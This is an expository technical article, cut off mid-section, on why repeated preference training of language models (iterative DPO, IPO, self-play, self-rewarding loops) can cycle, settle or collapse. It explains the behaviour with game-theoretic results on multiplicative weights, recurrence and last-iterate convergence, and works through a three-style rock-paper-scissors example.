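# Cycling in repeated preference training of language models, and what it reveals about the preference data or the judge

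## What is repeated preference training, and what would it mean for it to cycle?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the winner more likely. Developers can do this once, on a fixed set of comparisons, or repeatedly. In repeated training, the model writes new answers, the judge compares them, and training shifts the model toward the winners. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round.

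Each pass is a *round*, and the model saved at the end of it is a *checkpoint*. The *policy* is the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The *judge* can be a group of people, a network trained to imitate their choices, or a language model with grading instructions. If the judge's preferences form a ranking, training can move the policy toward the answers at the top. But if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no answer ranks highest, and the policy may move from one kind of answer to the next until it returns to where it started.

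### One round, step by step

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical loop. The researchers split about 60,000 prompts into three portions, one per round. For each prompt, the current policy, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, generated five answers. A much smaller model called PairRM then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers kept the answers with the highest and lowest average results, trained the policy on them, and started the next round from the new checkpoint.

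Other loops keep the same steps (generate, judge, train, redeploy) but change the judge or the training formula. *Iterative DPO* repeats direct preference optimization. An early version, by Xu and others in 2023, used a fixed reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, as the judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, classes iterative DPO as an on-policy method, one that learns from the current policy's own answers. *Iterative IPO* uses a different formula, identity preference optimization. In *self-play against a preference judge*, the variant Wu and colleagues used, an answer gains probability according to how often the judge prefers it to the policy's other answers.

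In *self-rewarding training*, the model grades its own answers instead of relying on an outside judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write four answers to each prompt and grade them out of five. They averaged three grades for each answer, trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and repeated the process to produce a sequence of models. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers, the second model won 55.5% of its comparisons with the first, lost 11.7% and tied the rest. The third won 47.7% against the second and lost 12.5%. It also beat the first by a large margin, as we would expect if the models were improving rather than cycling, but the sequence had only three models.

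In such a loop the policy is also the judge, so the judge changes every round. Within one round its grades always form a ranking, so its preferences cannot be circular. But the grading standard can change between rounds, and a policy that follows it could return to earlier behavior. The survey also describes Meta-Rewarding, a variant that deliberately trains the model's judging as well as its answering, on the grounds that a judge that doesn't improve limits what the policy can learn.

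### The DPO and IPO objectives

DPO rests on the *Bradley-Terry model*, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Each answer $y$ has a score $r(y)$, and the chance that it beats another answer depends only on the difference in scores:

$$p(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning. Training usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model before preference training. The penalty is $\tau$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

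Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the best policy for this goal is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\tau)$. The relation also works backwards: the policy's own probabilities reveal a score for every answer, up to a constant. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry formula removes the need for a separate reward model. What remains is a loss over pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$:

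$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

In words, training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against the reference policy.

The trouble comes when the judge is nearly certain. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered two answers, the first of which always wins. Bradley-Terry can express "always" only with an infinite difference in scores, so DPO moves all the probability to the first answer, whatever the value of $\tau$. Their alternative, IPO, drops the scores and maximises the win rate itself:

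$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the source of the answers under comparison. On actual pairs this becomes a squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right],$$

which gives the gap between winner and loser a finite target. In the two-answer example, with a reference policy split evenly, IPO gives the winning answer 62% of the probability at $\tau=1$ and 99% at $\tau=0.1$. The penalty keeps working.

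Repetition adds a choice that a single pass does not have. If the reference policy stays fixed, the penalty ties the whole run to one place. If developers refresh it every round, the penalty limits only the length of one step, and the policy can travel any distance given enough steps. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, treat this as a dial, and add a second one for the *on-policy share*, the fraction of compared answers that come from the current policy. (Their symbol $\beta$ is the inverse of $\tau$ here, which is easy to trip over.) With both dials at their maximum, the exact solution of IPO in round $t$ is

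$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(p(y\succ\pi_t)/\tau\big),$$

where $p(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the chance that $y$ beats an answer drawn from the current policy. Wu and colleagues' self-play method approximates the same rule. The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also resets the reference every round, but takes the log-probability of an answer under the current policy as its reward. Each round then favours whatever the policy already found likely.

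### Preferences without a ranking

Suppose answers to a prompt come in three styles: short, thorough and friendly. The judge prefers thorough answers to short ones because they are more useful, friendly answers to thorough ones because they are more pleasant, and short answers to friendly ones because they are less tiresome, each with probability 0.7. Each entry in the *preference matrix* is the probability that the judge prefers the row's style to the column's.

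| | Short | Thorough | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Thorough** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Friendly** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

These preferences are *intransitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors. No Bradley-Terry scores can produce them, because thorough would have to score above short, friendly above thorough, and short above friendly. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three styles the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The part of a preference matrix that no scores can reproduce is called its *cyclic component*. In this table, it accounts for every departure from 50%.

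Whether a judge can have intransitive preferences depends on its type. A fixed reward model cannot, because it gives each answer one number. PairRM compares two answers at a time, so it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A population's preferences can also form a circle when no individual's do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers and three equally common types of people. Each type firmly prefers one answer in a different pair and chooses at random in the other two pairs. The population as a whole therefore prefers the second answer to the first, the first to the third and the third to the second, by two to one each time.

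Munos and colleagues proposed a different target for such cases, taken from game theory. In a game between two policies, each policy's payoff is its *win rate*, the probability that the judge prefers its answer to the other's. A *Nash policy* is one that no other policy beats more than half the time. When one answer beats all the others, the Nash policy always gives that answer. In the three-style example, it uses each style a third of the time, and every opponent wins exactly half its comparisons against it. Adding a KL penalty changes the target. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved that IPO with a fixed reference and fully on-policy answers can settle only at the Nash policy of a game that includes the penalty, though this does not guarantee that training settles.

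### A policy that keeps winning and gets nowhere

We start with a policy that gives 60% short answers and 20% of each other style, and apply the update above with $\tau=0.2$. Short answers are common at first, so thorough answers win often and gain probability. Once thorough answers are common, friendly ones win, and then short ones do.

| Round | Short | Thorough | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
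| 3 | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| 7 | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| 13 | 61% | 1% | 38% |

Every checkpoint in this run beats the one before it, because the update always moves probability toward answers that do better against the current policy. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor would see thirteen improvements in a row. But checkpoint 13 wins only about 46% of the time against checkpoint 3. The swings also widen as the run goes on, and when preferences are circular, this update provably moves away from the Nash policy.

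In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) simulated a more lopsided game of this kind, with preferences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 around the circle. Iterative IPO and Wu and colleagues' self-play method both circled. Iterative DPO jumped between answers, putting almost all its probability on one at a time. The simulations used three possible answers and no language model, so they show that the training rules can circle, but not whether real runs do.

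### Five behaviours that are easy to confuse

A training log usually contains a few quantities per round, such as win rate, average length and distance from the reference policy, and very different processes can produce similar curves for these quantities.

*Settling* means that successive checkpoints differ less and less as the policy approaches a fixed point. This can happen even when the judge's preferences are circular. Chen and colleagues built preference matrices from human ratings of four answers to a prompt. In an example where the matrix contained a cycle, the policy settled when the updates were small and the reference stayed mostly fixed.

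In a *damped oscillation*, the policy cycles with smaller and smaller swings until it settles. This happens in the three-style example if the reference each round is an even blend (a geometric average) of the current policy and a fixed policy that gives each style a probability of one third. The lead still passes from short to thorough to friendly and back to short, but the swings shrink, and by round 7 every style is within four percentage points of one third. Over the first four or five rounds, it would be hard to tell this run from the one in the table.

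From here on, *cycling* means that the policy repeatedly returns near its earlier positions, in the same order, without settling. *Oscillation* is a broader term for any repeated rise and fall in a logged quantity, whatever the cause.

*Steady drift* is movement in one direction with no return. Answer length is the familiar example. In Wu and colleagues' iterative IPO baseline, average length on a standard test went from 1,693 to 2,660 to 2,760 over three rounds, while the win rate rose and then slipped. A win rate can therefore reverse even when the policy keeps moving in the same direction.

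*Collapse* means that the policy puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens when the preferences form a sufficiently consistent ranking and the reference follows the policy completely. So the same aggressive settings can produce a cycle with one judge and a collapse with another. A cycle can also look like a collapse for a while. At round 10 in the table, 86% of answers are friendly, and a developer who stopped there might reasonably report a collapse.

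These behaviours are easy to see in a three-row table with known preferences, but real runs provide much less information. The example took thirteen rounds to return to mostly short answers, whereas Wu and colleagues stopped after three. Liu and colleagues ran 42 rounds with a small language model, but noted that runs of that length were rare. Can we recognise cycling from the records of a real run and distinguish it from the other four behaviours? If a cycle is real, does it mean that the people who supplied the preference data disagree with one another, that individuals contradict themselves, or that the cycle exists only in the model used in their place?

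## Why do learning algorithms go round in circles in zero-sum games?

Game theorists have proved that the update rule in the three-style example, along with a large family of related rules, generally fails to settle when the best options beat one another in a circle. The cycling is therefore not peculiar to that example's rule and table of preferences.

Their results concern *zero-sum games*, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Comparisons under a fixed judge are zero-sum if a policy's payoff is its win rate minus one half. A policy that wins 60% of the time scores +0.1 and its opponent scores −0.1. Let $A_{ij}$ be the payoff of answer $i$ against answer $j$. Swapping the answers flips the sign, so $A_{ij}=-A_{ji}$. A table with this property is called *skew-symmetric*. Every policy therefore scores zero against itself.

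### Multiplicative weights

Game theorists call the self-play update from the three-style example *multiplicative weights*. It multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with the answer's payoff against the current policy $p$:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^{\eta (Ap)_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta (Ap)_j}.$$

Here $(Ap)_i$ is the payoff of answer $i$ against $p$, $\eta=1/\tau$ is the step size, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The example uses $\tau=0.2$, so the step size is 5, which is rather large.

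As the steps become smaller and more frequent, the rule approaches a smooth motion, the *replicator dynamics*:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(Ap)_i.$$

Biologists use the same equation for competing types in a population. A type spreads when it does better than average, and here the average is always zero.

### Why the policy can only orbit

Suppose there is an *interior* Nash policy $p^*$, one that gives every answer some probability. No answer can score above zero against $p^*$, by the definition of a Nash policy. None can score below zero either, because $p^*$ uses every answer and would then score below zero against itself. So every answer scores exactly zero, or $Ap^*=0$. Under the replicator dynamics,

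$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_i p_i^*\log p_i=\sum_i p_i^*(Ap)_i=p^{*\top}Ap=-p^\top Ap^*=0.$$

The KL divergence from $p^*$ to $p$ is a constant minus this sum, so it never changes, and a policy that starts away from equilibrium gets no closer to it by this measure.

In the three-style example, $p^*$ gives each style a third, so the result implies that the product of the three shares stays fixed. The run started at 60%, 20% and 20%, which gives a product of 0.024, compared with 0.037 at equilibrium. In continuous time, each share would therefore keep swinging between about 12.6% and 60%.

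Constant distance alone does not prove that the policy returns to where it started. Boone and Piliouras (2019) proved in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that every path is a closed loop when there are three answers and an interior Nash policy.

### Changing the learning rule does not help much

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of algorithms called *follow the regularised leader*. A learner in this family keeps a running total of each option's payoffs and chooses the strategy with the best total after subtracting a penalty, called the *regulariser*. The penalty stops the learner from immediately switching entirely to the option with the highest total. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, and a squared penalty gives a form of gradient ascent.

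In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied two such learners in continuous time, in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. They proved that from almost every starting point, the pair of strategies returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This is called *Poincaré recurrence*. It holds for any continuous, strictly convex regulariser that meets a mild smoothness condition, and the two players can use different ones. Changing the regulariser changes the shape of the orbit, but the players still don't converge.

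The proof tracks the differences between the options' running totals. In these coordinates the motion preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points can stretch and twist but cannot shrink to a point. A conserved quantity, which generalises the KL distance, keeps the paths from running off to infinity. Poincaré's theorem then guarantees that almost all of them return close to where they started.

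A result that holds for "almost every starting point" may not cover preference training, where one policy often plays itself. Self-play corresponds to two players who always have identical strategies, and such pairs have measure zero among all pairs of strategies. Boone and Piliouras closed this gap by proving that self-play with skew-symmetric payoffs is recurrent if and only if an interior Nash policy exists.

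If no interior Nash policy exists, training eliminates the answers that no equilibrium uses, but it can still cycle among the rest. Boone and Piliouras added a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, one that loses heavily to the other three. The policy dropped the bad move and went to the equilibrium when it started with equal probabilities for all four moves. When the starting probabilities were slightly unequal, it still dropped the bad move but then approached a loop among rock, paper and scissors.

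The recurrence theorem does not limit how long the policy takes to return, and with more than three answers, it does not guarantee that the policy cycles through them in a regular order.

### A mass on a spring

Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, showed that these learning rules follow the equations physicists use for systems without friction. Their simplest case is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. When both players use gradient ascent, the first player's strategy changes like the position of a mass on a spring, and the second player's changes like the mass's momentum. The squared distance from equilibrium corresponds to energy and stays constant.

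A mass on a spring moves fastest as it passes its resting point, so it doesn't settle there. Similarly, when the first player reaches the equilibrium strategy of 50% heads, the second player is as far from equilibrium as it ever gets, so the first player has a reason to keep changing its strategy.

### Why finite steps spiral outward

Training in separate rounds makes the cycling worse. Each round moves the learner in a straight line along the tangent to its orbit, which takes it outside the orbit, just as a step along the tangent to a circle ends outside the circle. Bailey and Piliouras proved this. Their proof uses the fact that the region inside the orbit, in the space of running totals, is convex, and a tangent to a convex region cannot enter it.

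The first round of the three-style example shows the effect in numbers.

| | Short | Thorough | Friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Payoff × step size | 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Multiply share by | 1 | 1.492 | 0.670 | |
| Result | 0.600 | 0.298 | 0.134 | 1.032 |
| Share after dividing by 1.032 | 0.581 | 0.289 | 0.130 | 1 |

The three multipliers cancel out, so the product of the shares is still 0.024. But the new numbers add up to 1.032. Dividing each by 1.032, so that they sum to 1, lowers the product to 0.0218, which means the policy is now farther from equilibrium.

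Each round, the KL distance grows by exactly $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\eta (Ap)_i}$ under the current policy. An average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, and the average payoff is zero, so $Z\geq 1$. The distance stays the same only at equilibrium. Over the thirteen rounds of the example, it rises from 0.14 to 0.98. This growth is why friendly answers reached 86%, while no style exceeds 60% on the continuous orbit.

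Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. For small steps, the growth per round is roughly proportional to the square of the step size. Halving the step quarters the growth per round, but a lap takes twice as many rounds, so the growth per lap only halves. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proved that when there is a fully mixed equilibrium, any constant step size eventually drives the strategies to the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. Some researchers had expected the step-by-step rule to behave like its continuous version.

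The algorithms can keep moving after they reach the boundary, and *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes erratic movement near it. In the three-style example, each lap also takes more rounds as the spiral widens, because rare styles take time to recover. A style's share can grow by at most a factor of 2.72 per round, so a style that has fallen to 0.1% needs at least seven rounds to get back to half of all answers.

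### The average settles, but the last policy does not

Theorists call the final policy of a run the *last iterate* and the equal mixture of all the run's policies the *average iterate*. In the three-style run, the mixture of all fourteen checkpoints is 26.3% short, 32.5% thorough and 41.2% friendly, which is much closer to equal thirds than most of the checkpoints are. The best possible opponent wins 51.8% of comparisons against this mixture, 57.4% against the final checkpoint and 66% against checkpoint 10.

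The reason involves *regret*, which is how much better the best single answer, picked in hindsight, would have done against the whole sequence of policies than the policies themselves did. In self-play, each policy scores zero against itself, so the regret comes entirely from the best single answer's payoffs. An answer's payoff against the mixture of all the policies is the average of its payoffs against each one, so the best answer's lead over the mixture equals the regret per round. A *no-regret* algorithm makes the regret per round shrink toward zero, so the lead shrinks toward zero too. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version for several players.

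This argument doesn't depend on where the individual policies go, so they can circle while their average converges. However, multiplicative weights is only guaranteed to be no-regret if its steps shrink over time. With a fixed step, its average regret is only guaranteed to come within a margin of zero that depends on the step size.

The average is also awkward to use because, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path*, it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks. Averaging the networks' weights is not the same as averaging their probabilities. A developer could reproduce the average exactly by keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each prompt, but would then have to store and serve all of them.

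The guarantee also assumes that the game stays the same. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies games whose payoffs vary periodically while the equilibrium stays fixed. The strategies were still recurrent, but their average could fail to converge to the equilibrium. Averaging may therefore be unreliable in self-rewarding training, where the judge changes every round.

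### Does learning from samples force the cycling?

So far the learner has known its exact payoffs. In practice it has to estimate them from a limited number of sampled answers, and with multiplicative weights the resulting noise doesn't make the policy settle at the equilibrium. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), when players learn from sampled moves, their average strategies approach an approximate equilibrium, but their actual strategies spend almost all their time near the boundary of the strategy space. Once they leave a region in the interior, the expected time to return to it is infinite.

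Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, asked whether the no-regret property itself is to blame. They considered games with two players, two moves each and a single equilibrium in which both players mix their moves. Each player sees only the moves the other makes, and not the probabilities behind them. The result covers algorithms with three properties:

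- Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, which is the best possible rate.
- The algorithm responds only to the average of the opponent's past moves, ignoring their order.
- In any given round, its response moves in one direction as that average rises.

If both players use such algorithms, their strategies cannot reliably converge to the equilibrium.

Even when the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, the observed frequency of its moves after $t$ rounds will be off by around $1/\sqrt{t}$ by chance. A learner with optimal regret can't ignore a deviation of that size, because it might reflect a real change. If the opponent had switched to a single move for some multiple of $\sqrt{t}$ rounds, a learner that didn't adjust would exceed the permitted regret. So the learner has to change its strategy by a fixed amount, and chance deviations large enough to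 trigger that change keep occurring.

No one has proved that every optimal no-regret algorithm behaves this way. Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that the third condition is unnecessary, and they extend the result to some algorithms that give recent moves extra weight. I'd be wary of applying the theorem directly to language models, because its players see one move per round, while a preference-training loop can judge many answers before each update, which reduces the noise.

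### Looking ahead, or pulling back

The outward spiral comes from using payoffs measured at the start of each step. A *proximal* update uses the payoffs at the end of the step instead:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{\eta(Ap')_i}}{Z}.$$

The KL distance again changes by $\log Z$, but now it falls. Rearranging the formula shows that $1/Z$ is the average of $e^{-\eta(Ap')_i}$ under the *new* policy, so $1/Z\geq 1$ and $\log Z\leq 0$. In the picture, the step now lies along the tangent to the orbit at the point where the step ends, so it must have started outside that orbit.

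The new policy appears on both sides of the formula, so finding it means solving an equation every round. An *extragradient* update approximates the solution by taking a trial step, measuring the payoffs there, and using them to take the real step from the original policy. An *optimistic* update avoids the second measurement by extrapolating. It replaces $Ap_t$ with $2Ap_t-Ap_{t-1}$, which is what the next round's payoffs would be if they changed by the same amount as in the last round.

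Pulling the policy toward a fixed point each round also stops the orbit, like friction on the spring. The blended reference policy did this in the damped version of the three-style example. The next table compares the methods on that example, using a linear approximation that holds near the equilibrium.

| Update | Change in distance per round, step size 5 | Step size 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplicative weights | +15% | +4% |
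| Optimistic | 0% | −5% |
| Extragradient | −12% | −4% |
| Proximal | −13% | −4% |
| Plain, with even blend toward equal thirds | −24% | −42% |

The optimistic update fails at a step size of 5 because its extrapolation is too crude for steps that long. At a step size of 2.5, it spirals inward like the others.

The pull seems to work best in this example, where its fixed point happens to be the equilibrium. Usually nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, and a pull toward some other policy makes the run settle between that policy and the equilibrium. A weaker pull lets the run settle closer to the equilibrium but takes longer to damp the swings. If the pull is too weak for the step size, the policy still spirals outward.

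Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games when payoffs are exact. But Cai and colleagues point to a later proof that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow in some games. The guarantee also depends on the exact payoffs, because the impossibility result of Muthukumar and colleagues covers optimistic methods that learn from sampled moves. Several training methods for language models build on these ideas, as do attempts to stabilise generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete.

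### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on how fast the last iterate can converge. Cai and colleagues found a way to turn an algorithm whose average strategy converges into one whose last iterate converges. Each player plays the running average of the strategies the original algorithm has proposed, and works out from the payoffs what the latest proposal would have earned. With full payoff information, the error after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $\log d/T$, where $d$ is the number of options. This bound grows only logarithmically with $d$, which is attractive for language because the number of possible answers is enormous. But the method still needs a running average of policies, which is hard to compute with neural networks.

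Convergence is slower when players see only the payoff of the move they made. Cai and colleagues reached a rate of $T^{-1/5}$ in this setting. Fiegel and colleagues proved that if the players also can't communicate or see each other's moves, no method can guarantee a last-iterate rate better than $T^{-1/4}$ (measured by the root-mean-square error), and they gave algorithms that essentially achieve it. Averages can converge at $T^{-1/2}$, where halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, compared with sixteen times as many at $T^{-1/4}$. The last iterate converges more slowly because a player close to equilibrium makes all of its opponent's options look almost equally good, which leaves the opponent little to learn from. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) achieved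 $T^{-1/4}$ with high probability for a broader class of games, though their players observe the expected payoff of a whole strategy instead of the result of one sampled move.

Preference training may avoid the slower rate, because the training loop has access to both answers in every comparison. Fiegel and colleagues note that players who can observe each other's moves could estimate the whole payoff table and recover the $T^{-1/2}$ rate, if they keep trying every option often enough. Trying every option is feasible with three styles of answer, but much harder with all the answers a language model could write.

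## When does a preference-training loop cycle, settle or collapse?

The three-style policy spiralled outward when the reference policy followed it completely and settled when the reference was half fixed. Chen and colleagues' model of iterative IPO covers both cases and everything between them. It gives a formula for the point at which rock-paper-scissors preferences start to produce a cycle, and the same calculation gives the number of rounds per cycle.

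### The model and its dials

The model has a finite list of answers and a fixed judge. Each round begins by building a reference policy and a source of opponents from the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha},\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\,\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_0.$$

The *reference refresh* $\alpha$ is 0 when the reference never changes and 1 when the current policy replaces it every round. The on-policy share is $\lambda$, and the remaining opponents come from a fixed source $\pi_0$, such as a frozen earlier model. The next policy is the exact IPO solution for that reference and those opponents, which in logarithms is

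$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y)=\alpha\log\pi_t(y)+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\beta\,p(y\succ\mu_t)+\text{constant}.$$

The step strength $\beta$ is $1/\tau$, the same quantity as the step size $\eta$ in the last section.

Only the $\beta$ term depends on the judge, and it can reverse the policy's direction only if the opponents change. With $\lambda=0$, every answer meets the same opponents and gets the same push in every round, so even a judge with perfectly circular preferences can't produce a cycle.

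Many real loops are at the other extreme, $\alpha=1$, where each round's policy becomes the reference for the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes standard iterative DPO this way.

The model also shows where a loop ends up if it settles. When all opponents are on-policy, a policy $\pi^*$ that no longer changes must satisfy

$$\log\pi^*(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\,p(y\succ\pi^*)+\text{constant}.$$

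Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give an equation of this form for the equilibrium of a preference game with a KL penalty, and note that the equilibrium is unique. Here the strength of the penalty is $(1-\alpha)\tau$, so a developer who sets $\alpha=0.9$ is aiming for the equilibrium of a game with penalty strength $\tau/10$.

### A turn and a stretch

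In rock-paper-scissors with margin $a$, each answer beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$. The three-style example has $a=0.2$. Suppose the fixed reference and the fixed source both give each answer a third. Let $\delta_t$ be the policy's deviation from equal thirds, which is three numbers that add up to zero. For small deviations the update becomes

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Big(\alpha I+\frac{\beta\lambda}{3}A\Big)\delta_t,$$

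where $A$ is the payoff table from the last section.

Three numbers that add up to zero can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. Multiplying by $A$ turns the arrow by 90 degrees and scales it by $\sqrt3\,a$. The new deviation is therefore the sum of two arrows at right angles: the old one times $\alpha$, and the old one turned by 90 degrees and multiplied by $a\beta\lambda/\sqrt3$. Pythagoras gives the factor by which the length changes, and trigonometry gives the angle of the turn:

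$$\rho=\sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}},\qquad \theta=\arctan\frac{a\beta\lambda}{\sqrt3\,\alpha}.$$

In the language of complex numbers, the multipliers are $\alpha\pm i\,a\beta\lambda/\sqrt3$. If $\rho$ is above 1 the swings grow, and if it is below 1 they die away. So the loop is unstable when

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1,$$

which is Chen and colleagues' condition. A full lap takes $2\pi/\theta$ rounds.

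| Case | $\alpha$ | $a$ | $\beta\lambda$ | Change in swing per round | Rounds per lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-style run | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | +15% | 12 |
| Three-style run, reference half fixed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | −24% | 7 |
| Small steps | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | +1.5% | 37 |
| Large steps | 0.45 | 0.3 | 8 | +46% | 5 |

The actual three-style run took 13 rounds, so the formula is only slightly off even though that run started far from equal thirds.

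The case with small steps would be very hard to spot in practice. A lap takes 37 rounds, so a developer who stopped after three would see a turn of about 30 degrees and would probably call it steady drift. The swings grow, but only by about 70% per lap.

The formulas also limit how slow a growing cycle can be. The cosine of the turn each round is $\alpha/\rho$. When the cycle is growing, $\rho$ is above 1, so the cosine is below $\alpha$ and the policy turns by more than $\arccos\alpha$ each round. A growing cycle therefore takes fewer than 14 rounds per lap with $\alpha=0.9$, and fewer than six with $\alpha=0.5$. A cycle can be slow without dying out only if the reference follows the policy almost completely.

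These results hold only near the fixed point. Farther out, the behaviour depends on whether part of the reference stays fixed. With $\alpha=1$, the policy keeps spiralling toward the boundary, as in the last section. With $\alpha<1$, the fixed part of the reference stops any answer's share from shrinking to zero, so the swings grow to a certain size and stay there. In a simulation of the case with large steps, the swings level off with the leading answer peaking at around 80% and the rarest falling to around 2%. A lap then takes slightly more than five rounds, close to the prediction.

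The model also assumes that every round finds the exact IPO solution, whereas a real round is a limited number of gradient steps. Suppose each round covers only a fraction $s$ of the distance to the solution, measured in log-probabilities. The loop then behaves as if the step strength were $s\beta$ and the refresh were $1-s(1-\alpha)$. For the case with large steps, $s=0.1$ gives $\beta\lambda=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.945$. The cycle becomes a damped oscillation whose swings shrink by 4 or 5% per round, and a lap takes about 43 rounds. But at $\alpha=1$, shorter rounds slow the spiral and leave it unstable.

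### When the loop has to settle

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for any number of answers and any judge. If

$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\|A\|_2<1,$$

there is exactly one fixed point, and the policy reaches it from every starting point that gives each answer some probability. The norm $\|A\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the payoff table can stretch a list of numbers. For rock-paper-scissors it is $\sqrt3\,a$.

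The proof tracks the gap between the log-probabilities of two copies of the loop that start from different policies, ignoring any constant added to all of them. Each round, the $\alpha$ term shrinks the gap to a fraction $\alpha$ of its size. The judge's term can widen it again, because the two policies supply different opponents. But the resulting gap in probabilities is at most half the gap in log-probabilities, and the payoff table multiplies it by at most $\|A\|_2$. If the combined factor from both terms is below 1, the copies get closer every round and must converge to the same policy.

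The next table compares this guarantee with the instability condition for the three-style judge.

| $\alpha$ | Must settle if $\beta\lambda$ is below | Equal thirds is unstable if $\beta\lambda$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.058 | 1.2 |

Between the two limits, a policy that starts near equal thirds settles, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a policy starting far away will. The damped three-style run, at $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta\lambda=5$, is between these limits and settles anyway.

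Chen and colleagues call their condition conservative, and it is even more so for language models. In the worst case the norm is $(K-1)/2$ for $K$ answers, so the guaranteed range shrinks as the number of answers grows. They also offer a version that counts only the non-tied comparisons for each answer, which helps if most pairs are ties.

But the number of answers is the wrong measure of the risk of cycling. Suppose each of the three styles comes in a thousand equally likely wordings, and the judge ignores wording. The shares of the three styles change exactly as before, but the norm is a thousand times larger. The guarantee then requires $\beta\lambda$ to be a thousand times smaller, even though cycling is no more likely.

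### Preferences that cannot rotate

The norm $\|A\|_2$ can be large even when no cycling is possible, so it can't in general measure the part of the preferences that can cause cycling, contrary to what Chen and colleagues say.

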